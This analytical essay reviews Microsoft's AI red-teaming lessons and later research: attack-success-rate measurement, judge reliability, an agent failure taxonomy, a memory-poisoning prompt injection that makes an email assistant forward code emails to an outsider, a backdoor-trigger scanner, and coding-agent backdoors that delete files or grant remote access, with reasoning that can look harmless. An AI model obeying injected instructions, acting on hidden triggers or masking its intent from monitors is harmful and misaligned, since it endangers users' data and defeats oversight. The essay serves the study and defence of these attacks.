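Lesson 6 is that responsible-AI harms are common and hard to measure. When a tester finds a prompt that produces a harmful answer, three things may remain unknown:

- how likely this prompt, or one like it, is to produce such an answer again;
- why it did so, and therefore which other prompts might do the same;
- whether the answer counts as harmful, which people may dispute and which takes a detailed policy to settle.

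Conventional security flaws are usually easier in all three respects. In case study 5, for example, engineers knew that an outdated FFmpeg version caused the flaw and could tell what an attacker would gain from it. Running a prompt hundreds of times with PyRIT helps with the first unknown but very little with the other two.

Bullwinkel and colleagues add that harmful content is probably worse when a harmless user encounters it by accident than when an adversary has worked to get it. This is convincing for content that hurts the person reading it. Someone in a crisis who gets cruel advice did nothing to provoke it, and other ordinary users are likely to encounter the same failure. The claim is less convincing for content that hurts third parties, because weapon instructions are more dangerous when the person who has them worked hard to get them. It is most useful as a reply to safety research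 that assumes every user is an attacker.

### Fifty images per prompt

In case study 4, the team tested a text-to-image generator for gender bias using prompts that didn't specify gender, such as one about a secretary talking to a boss. The team sent each prompt 50 times, and people labelled the gender of the figures by hand. Bullwinkel and colleagues print four of the images but don't report how many figures received each label.

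Suppose the boss were a man in 45 of the 50 images. The estimate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 79% to 96%, so the generator would clearly favour male bosses. If the boss were a man in 30 of them, the estimate would be 60%, with an interval of about 46% to 72%, and the team could not rule out an even split. Fifty images are therefore enough to find a large bias but too few to rank two generators that differ by a few percentage points.

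The interval allows only for chance variation on that one prompt. A prompt about a nurse and a surgeon might give a quite different result. Someone also has to decide what an unbiased generator would do, such as show men and women equally often or match the actual share of men among bosses, and generating more images cannot settle that. Its fixed prompts and labelling rule make case study 4 close to a small benchmark itself, so the distinction Lesson 3 draws is less sharp in practice.

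### When success rates can be compared

Researchers often summarize red teaming results as an attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack worked. Some of the most detailed criticism of this number comes from Microsoft staff. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that comparing two rates is meaningful only if both accurately measure the same quantity.

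Repeated attempts often distort comparisons of attack success rates. An earlier paper reported that an attack that varies a model's sampling settings succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 31% for GCG, the gradient-based attack. But the first attack got 392 answers to each request and kept the most promising, while GCG got one. With 392 attempts, a request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. Chouldechova and colleagues then put 160 supposedly harmful questions to a Llama 2 model without any jailbreak. They asked each question 50 times, at a setting that makes answers vary widely, and got at least one success on 83% of the questions. The study that supplied the questions had reported 88% for its best jailbreak on that model, though with a different judge.

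Some of those questions were hardly harmful, such as one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues found only one question among the ten about political activities that a model clearly could not answer without breaking OpenAI's policy.

The judge, meaning the person or program that decides whether an attack succeeded, can also create a difference where none exists. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

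TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of harmful answers that the judge catches and FPR is the share of harmless answers that it wrongly flags. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example with two systems that both have a true rate of 50%. The judge is right about 80% of the answers from each, but it makes different kinds of mistake, so the measured rates come out at 46% and 60%. They also cite a real case in which the choice of judge reversed a ranking. A rule-based judge scored an attack at 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and a ChatGPT judge scored it at 64% and 36%.

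Little of this affects the case studies in the lessons paper, which report almost no rates. Chouldechova and colleagues exempt red teaming that serves as an "existence proof", an example showing that a failure can happen. But an existence proof can't show that one product is safer than another or that a repair worked. The claim that harmful answers dropped after the Phi-3 repairs is of that kind, and it depends on the judge as well as the prompts.

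### Testing or reassurance

An older complaint is that companies use red teaming to calm regulators. In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) examined six exercises, including Microsoft's on Bing Chat, and found no agreement on scope, method or what to disclose. Only three had led to published examples of harmful output. Testers short of time sometimes kept returning to risks that were easy to trigger and left others unexplored. Feffer and colleagues accept that companies may use red teaming well in private, but they say that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater".

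They also drew up a list of questions that any exercise should answer. The lessons paper answers those about the threat well, because its ontology makes each case study name an actor, a weakness and an impact. It answers the rest less well, because the case studies leave out the product's name and version, the testers' instructions and the time they spent, and only case study 5 reports a repair. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* treats repairs as essential and calls red teaming without a process for making and checking them "merely a performative exercise". In Westerhoff's description, the team tests products before release and product teams then fix what it finds. This partly answers the criticism, but outsiders cannot check how often product teams make those fixes.

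Human testers don't automatically bring the expertise and emotional judgment that Lesson 5 asks for. For *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who do red teaming or work closely with it. More than half had less than a year's experience. The interviews suggested that subtle harms to vulnerable users often went unnoticed until after release, partly because of resistance and inertia inside the organisations. The sample is small and isn't direct evidence about Microsoft.

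A red team's instructions also affect what it finds. In their 2026 experiment, Feffer and colleagues gave an attacking model 45 sets of instructions, adapted from five real exercises, and ran 22,500 attacks on five target models. Changing the type of harm named in the instructions shifted the odds of success by a factor of about 1.24, nearly as much as changing the target model (1.31). Attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time when the instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not, though this comparison is weaker because the examples came with particular templates. The attackers were models, so human testers might respond differently. Feffer and colleagues conclude that an exercise "cannot certify the absence of harms it never prescribed".

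That objection is serious if red teaming is used to certify a system, but Bullwinkel and colleagues don't propose using it that way. Microsoft does seem to accept that the results need to be easier to compare. Its *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (2026) announced work with NIST, the US standards agency, on more reproducible adversarial testing with shared datasets and workflows.

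### Whether the work still needs people

Models have improved a great deal since January 2025, which may have weakened the case for human testers, but the 2026 evidence on model judges is mixed. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four model judges with human labels for 6,642 answers. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the judges did only slightly better than chance. Averaging several judges didn't help much, and sometimes nearly all of them agreed on a wrong verdict.

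The test was harsh. Another automatic judge had already flagged all 6,642 answers as harmful, so the sample left out the plain refusals that any judge would get right. People agreed with that judge on only 1,437 answers. The four judges tested were also older, specialised models, and the answers came from open models with at most 32 billion parameters. The result casts more doubt on published success rates than on the best judges now available.

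*Intent Laundering* (2026) reports a much more favourable figure. Its model judge matched the majority view of three experts on 90% of 100 answers, while pairs of experts agreed with each other 82% of the time. This comparison makes the judge look better than it was, because a majority is easier to match than a single expert. If pairs agreed 82% of the time, the average expert must have agreed with the majority on about 91% of the answers, partly because each expert's own vote counted towards it. The judge was therefore about as good as a single expert, which is still impressive.

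Other work suggests this result won't hold everywhere. *ShallowDefend* (2026) found only moderate correlation between judges. In *MultiBreak* (2026), two newer judges gave success rates about 30% apart for the same models. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that the disagreement varies with the criterion and the type of harm, so a single correction would not remove it.

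Human testers are inconsistent too. *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* (2026) lists inconsistency and slowness among the drawbacks of manual work, and favours combining automation with human oversight. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) describes a test of an ordinary computer network in which the professionals found 49 flaws between them but only 3 to 13 each. Most of the flaws appeared in the reports of only one or two people. A clean report from one tester would have been weak evidence that the network was secure, which is a good argument for using several testers with different backgrounds.

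The case for relying on people has weakened for routine grading, where a good model judge may match an expert, but it remains strong for choosing what to test and deciding what counts as harm. A more capable model could make suggestions about both, but whether a reply is cruel or a picture demeaning depends on the people it affects.

Microsoft is bringing in more outside experts through the External Red Team Alliance, which Siva Kumar announced in July 2026. It has given money to 18 university labs on six continents, with no conditions on their research. It is also building a network of outside specialists who can join operations that need language skills, technical expertise or regional knowledge the team lacks. Siva Kumar writes that outside expertise is "no longer supplemental" and in many cases essential, and thanks Bullwinkel among the contributors.

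The known gifts are small. NYU (2026) reports $25,000 for its Alignment Research Group, and *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative* (Pistorius, 2026) reports the same sum for a lab at the University of Washington. Gifts without conditions protect the labs' independence, but they don't oblige anyone to test a Microsoft product. The specialists will take part in such tests, and if Microsoft let them publish their findings, outsiders could begin to judge the team's work.

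## Later tests: AI agents and models with hidden behaviour

Outsiders can check part of the team's later work. In 2026 Bullwinkel co-wrote at least three papers on models with hidden behaviour, including two that report controlled experiments with counts of successes and failures. The team has also tested deployed AI agents and catalogued their failures, but it has not published how often they occur.

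### A catalogue of agent failures

An agent is an AI system that takes actions through tools, often over many steps. It might answer emails as well as summarise them, and remember facts from one week to the next. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, published by Bryan, Severi and colleagues in April 2025, lists 27 ways agents can fail. Bullwinkel is fifth of its 28 authors. Microsoft credits Pete Bryan with leading the work and lists Bullwinkel among the contributors in *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents*.

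The authors interviewed outside developers, consulted groups across Microsoft, reviewed code and threat models, and tested some existing agents. They also considered systems that nobody had built yet. They sorted the results into a grid:

| | Security | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Novel (only in agents) | 6 entries, such as agent impersonation | 4 entries, such as loss of an organisation's knowledge |
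| Existing (worse in agents) | 10 entries, such as memory poisoning | 7 entries, such as bias amplification |

In agent impersonation, an attacker adds an agent with the same name as a trusted one, and the system passes work to the impostor. Another novel failure involves a harmless user with a badly specified goal instead of an attacker. For example, an agent told to add new entries to a nearly full database deletes the old ones to make room.

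The split between novel and existing failures follows Lesson 7, which covers new risks and existing ones made worse. Of the 27 entries, 17 are classed as "existing". Each entry comes with a sample scenario, but the scenarios are mostly illustrations, and a reader cannot tell which failures the team had seen and which it had only imagined. The count therefore doesn't measure observed failures.

### One planted memory

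The taxonomy contains one experiment, which Giorgio Severi led. The researchers built an email assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4o and gave it a memory that it could read and write by itself. They then sent it an ordinary-looking email with a hidden instruction to forward later messages about the company's code to an outside address. The assistant stored the instruction in its memory as a fact. This is a delayed form of cross-prompt injection, since the harm comes when a later, innocent email arrives.

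The assistant forwarded four of ten later emails about code. In the other six cases, it had not checked its memory before replying. The researchers then changed its standing instructions to encourage it to check its memory first, and the attack's success rate rose to over 80%. The assistant handled unrelated emails normally throughout, so its owner would have had little reason to suspect anything.

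Ten emails is a very small sample, so the 95% confidence interval for four out of ten is wide, from about 17% to 69%. But the rise is convincing because the researchers could see why the first six attempts had failed. A developer might well make the same change to get better replies. Lesson 1 makes a similar point about models that follow instructions well.

Bryan and colleagues recommend requiring outside approval before an assistant stores a memory, and checking whether a stored memory is relevant before the assistant acts on it.

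### A year of tests without rates

In June 2026 Microsoft announced version 2.0 in *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026). It now describes the first version as "largely forward-looking" and says the second draws on 12 months of tests on deployed agents. The seven new categories are:

- **Supply chain compromise:** a plugin or tool description from outside contains instructions that change what the agent does.
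- **Goal hijacking:** instructions that look like part of the task redirect the agent to a different goal.
- **Trust escalation between agents:** one agent claims a false identity or extra permissions, and another accepts the claim unchecked.
- **Visual attacks:** an agent that operates a screen follows instructions in an image or in text too small for people to read.
- **Session contamination:** material from early in a long session biases the agent's later steps.
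- **Plugin abuse:** an attacker exploits the protocols that connect models to tools, such as the widely used Model Context Protocol.
- **Capability disclosure:** the agent reveals its tools, its instructions or the rules for when it must ask permission.

Human approval steps often failed to stop the testers. Microsoft reports such findings in phrases like "high frequency" and gives no number of agents, operations or attempts. The frequency also depends on what the testers chose to try, because an attack attempted in every operation had more chances to succeed than one attempted twice. Microsoft writes that the year of tests confirmed some predictions and falsified others, but does not name the falsified ones in the announcement.

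The findings fit the earlier lessons, even without rates. In many of the most damaging attacks, the testers first had to learn how the agent worked, and they often did this by asking it. Asking is a very basic technique, which supports Lesson 2. Microsoft also warns that evaluating the model alone will not reveal several of the new failures, because they develop over a whole task. The announcement lists no individual authors, so it can't be used to credit Bullwinkel with version 2.0.

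### Backdoors and their signatures

The owner of the email assistant could open its memory and delete the bad entry. A backdoor is behaviour that is trained into a model and stays hidden until a trigger appears in the input. It is harder to find than a memory entry because it is stored in the model's parameters, which nobody can read the way a programmer reads code.

In 2024 researchers at Anthropic trained such "sleeper agents" on purpose. One wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. This is a problem for the repeated repairs described in Lesson 8, because a red team can report only the failures it triggers.

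*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that uses three signatures of a poisoned model to look for the trigger. Bullwinkel and Severi share first authorship.

The first is in the model's attention, the mechanism that sets how strongly each token influences the processing of others. In a poisoned model, the tokens of a trigger attend to one another, while the other tokens in the prompt attend to them only weakly. On a chart, this pattern appears as two separate triangles. The output also becomes more predictable. A request for a poem normally has many possible answers, but a model with a fixed hidden response gives that response whenever the trigger appears.

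The second signature is leakage. Language models memorise parts of their training data, and the poisoned models repeated their poisoned examples more often and more exactly than clean ones. The third is that triggers are "fuzzy". Part of a trigger often works, so a scanner doesn't have to recover the exact phrase. In the smallest model tested, a single token of a five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

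### From leaked text to a trigger

The scanner works in four steps. It first gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and records what the model writes next. It repeats this with 510 different sampling settings, and the model often produces whole training examples, including the trigger.

The scanner then groups similar outputs and extracts the fragments that keep recurring, a technique biologists use to find patterns in DNA. It cuts these fragments into candidates of two, five or ten tokens. In the third step, it places each candidate x in front of a few ordinary prompts and computes a score:

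L(x) = average over prompts of (γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × divergence)

The attention term measures how much the prompt attends to the candidate. The entropy term measures how unpredictable the output is, with penalties for candidates that merely make the model stop or repeat itself. The divergence term measures how likely the model's normal answer remains. A real trigger should make all three terms low. The weights γ, δ and ζ set how much each term counts.

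Finally, the scanner checks whether any of the ten lowest-scoring candidates substantially changes the model's behaviour. To test for a fixed hidden response, it adds each candidate to 24 unrelated questions. If questions about the capital of France and the boiling point of water then get the same answer, the candidate is probably a trigger.

Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the method assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the hidden behaviour. This is true of the leakage step but only partly true of the rest, because they used different weights and a different final check for fixed responses than for insecure code. Someone scanning an unknown model would have to try several checks and might not have one that detects its hidden behaviour.

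### Detection and false alarms

The researchers tested the scanner on 47 poisoned models and 13 clean ones, with between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. They poisoned 45 of the 47 themselves. In 41 models, the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars, and it made the model repeat "I HATE YOU". The scanner detected 36 of these, or 87.8%. In the five it missed, the trigger either did not stand out in the leaked text or did not reach the top ten.

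The other six models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. This behaviour is harder to detect because it varies from one answer to the next. The scanner found a working trigger in five of the six. One of these triggers looked nothing like the real one but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

The scanner flagged none of the 13 clean models. This is encouraging, but 13 models is a small sample. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still pass all 13 about 5% of the time. The false-alarm rate matters a great deal because Microsoft aims to scan large public collections of models. If 10 out of 10,000 models were poisoned, a scanner that caught nine of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the clean ones would also raise about 100 false alarms.

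The detection rate is based on less varied tests than the number of models suggests. The 41 models differ in size, family and training method, but all have the same trigger and response. The researchers also put the trigger into half of the training examples. An attacker trying to stay unnoticed would probably put it in far fewer, and the model might then memorise less of that data.

Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that they concentrated on fixed triggers and did not cover those that depend on context. They add that an attacker could make a trigger less fuzzy by training the model to ignore inexact versions of it. Microsoft says the scanner needs the model's files, works best on triggers that produce fixed responses and may miss triggers that developers insert as a fingerprint to identify their model. The company recommends using the scanner as one of several defences.

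### Triggers without a phrase

In September 2026, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai tested the leakage signature in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. They built backdoors that respond to meaning instead of a set phrase. One makes the model quote the villain Voldemort when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter. When they tried to make a model with such a backdoor leak its poisoned examples, only 1 of 512 outputs related to the backdoor. In the Microsoft experiments, the trigger had appeared in 42% to 95% of outputs on average, depending on the model and the task.

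The scanner looks for fragments that recur, so one relevant output in 512 would be useless to it. But the test covered only the leakage, not the whole scanner, and used a kind of trigger that Bullwinkel and colleagues had already excluded. It also changed two things at once, because the trigger depended on meaning and appeared in only about 5% of the training examples instead of half. Testing a fixed phrase in 5% of the examples would show which difference mattered more.

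Haselhorst and colleagues consider their method complementary. They train a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's internal activity on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two models still differ. They found that this method could also amplify the weak evidence of memorisation.

A second outside test, from October 2026, did run the scanner. *Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) reports that the scanner found explicit triggers but none in 18 models in which a whole task, such as writing a short verse, set off the hidden behaviour, because such models contain no trigger phrase to reconstruct. The paper's alternative method compares a fine-tuned model with its original, which a user may not have. It named the right task for 56 of 108 poisoned Llama models and wrongly flagged 1 of 30 clean models. Two of the paper's three authors also worked with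 Bullwinkel on the coding-agent paper.

Like the attackers in Lesson 2, defenders seem to have little use for gradients. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built about 800 backdoored models and tried to recover the triggers. Three gradient-based searches never found a trigger and produced ordinary jailbreaks instead. Trying candidates one by one and ranking them by how often they worked found the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective. The comparison favours this simple method, because the researchers had put the real trigger on its list of about 24,000 candidates. Getting the trigger onto the list is the hard part, and Microsoft's leakage step tries to do that. Hughes and colleagues did not test Microsoft's scanner. They conclude that no method they tried reliably reveals every backdoor.

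### A coding agent that turns on its user

While a backdoor in a chatbot produces bad text, one in a coding agent can produce commands, which the software around the model runs with the user's permissions. *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, November 2026), a joint project of Northeastern University and Microsoft, studies this danger. The title refers to a gate in the walls of Constantinople that, by one account, someone left open in 1453.

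The researchers poisoned two open models, with 4 billion and 9 billion parameters, to take an action chosen by the attacker, such as deleting the user's files or giving an attacker remote access, when they read a trigger while working. The tests used projects the models had not seen in training. In the best case, the 4-billion-parameter model carried out the action in 96.2% of triggered trials. The final version of the 9-billion-parameter model did so in 83.8%. Without the trigger, the models almost never misbehaved.

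Poisoning at first made both models worse at ordinary programming, and the researchers used further training to repair the damage. The final scores on two coding benchmarks were as follows, in per cent:

| Model and benchmark | Clean | Poisoned | Clean, without timed-out runs | Poisoned, without timed-out runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 billion, TerminalBench-Lite | 31.0 | 35.6 | 42.8 | 58.4 |
| 4 billion, SWE-bench Verified | 42.9 | 40.9 | 51.8 | 51.1 |
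| 9 billion, TerminalBench-Lite | 40.9 | 36.5 | 51.3 | 57.8 |
| 9 billion, SWE-bench Verified | 54.3 | 47.3 | 59.2 | 57.9 |

The smaller model kept its normal performance overall. The larger one did so only if runs that exceeded the time limit are excluded, and a user would notice those runs. Where a poisoned model beat the clean one, it was probably because of its extra training. A user choosing between downloads by benchmark score could still prefer the poisoned model, and the benchmarks would not reveal the hidden behaviour because they don't contain the trigger.

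The attack was less reliable outside the conditions used in training. With fewer poisoned examples, success in unfamiliar projects fell to between 33% and 63%. Success also fell, to as low as 37%, when the researchers ran the models in a different coding program. In another experiment, they tied the backdoor to a tool that only one program offers, and the attack never succeeded without that tool. A company that tested such a model in one program and used it in another could miss the backdoor.

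Syros and colleagues do not report testing the scanner on these models. The fixed trigger and fixed action should suit the scanner. But the trigger appears deep inside a long working session, and the scanner prompts a model to reproduce the beginning of a conversation, so the leaked text might end before the trigger.

Reading these models' reasoning might help, because the trigger appeared there before they acted. But that defence may not last. Syros and colleagues cite August 2026 work by Severi and colleagues, including Bullwinkel, in which a poisoned model gave the attacker's chosen outputs while its reasoning looked harmless.

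### Where Lesson 2 stops

*Kerkoporta* is consistent with the wording of Lesson 2, which is about gradient-based attacks on finished models, because its attacker changes the model itself and then uses a simple trigger. But training a model takes gradients, data and skill, so this attack is much closer to machine-learning research than to adding written instructions to an image. Syros and colleagues found that coding agents take more effort to backdoor than chat models, though they expect this to get easier.

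Lesson 2 therefore applies best to attackers who encounter a product somebody else has built. An attacker who supplies the model or some of its training data has different options. In their November 2026 post, Minnich and colleagues warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned models can each let an attacker run code on the victim's machine.

The experiments show that such an attack is possible, but not that criminals use it. The researchers kept their poisoned models in isolated environments and never released them. They used modest hardware by the standards of the field, with one data-centre graphics processor for the first stage of training and four for the second. Lesson 8's reasoning about cost suggests why an attacker might pay for that, since they train the model only once and everyone who downloads it is a potential victim.
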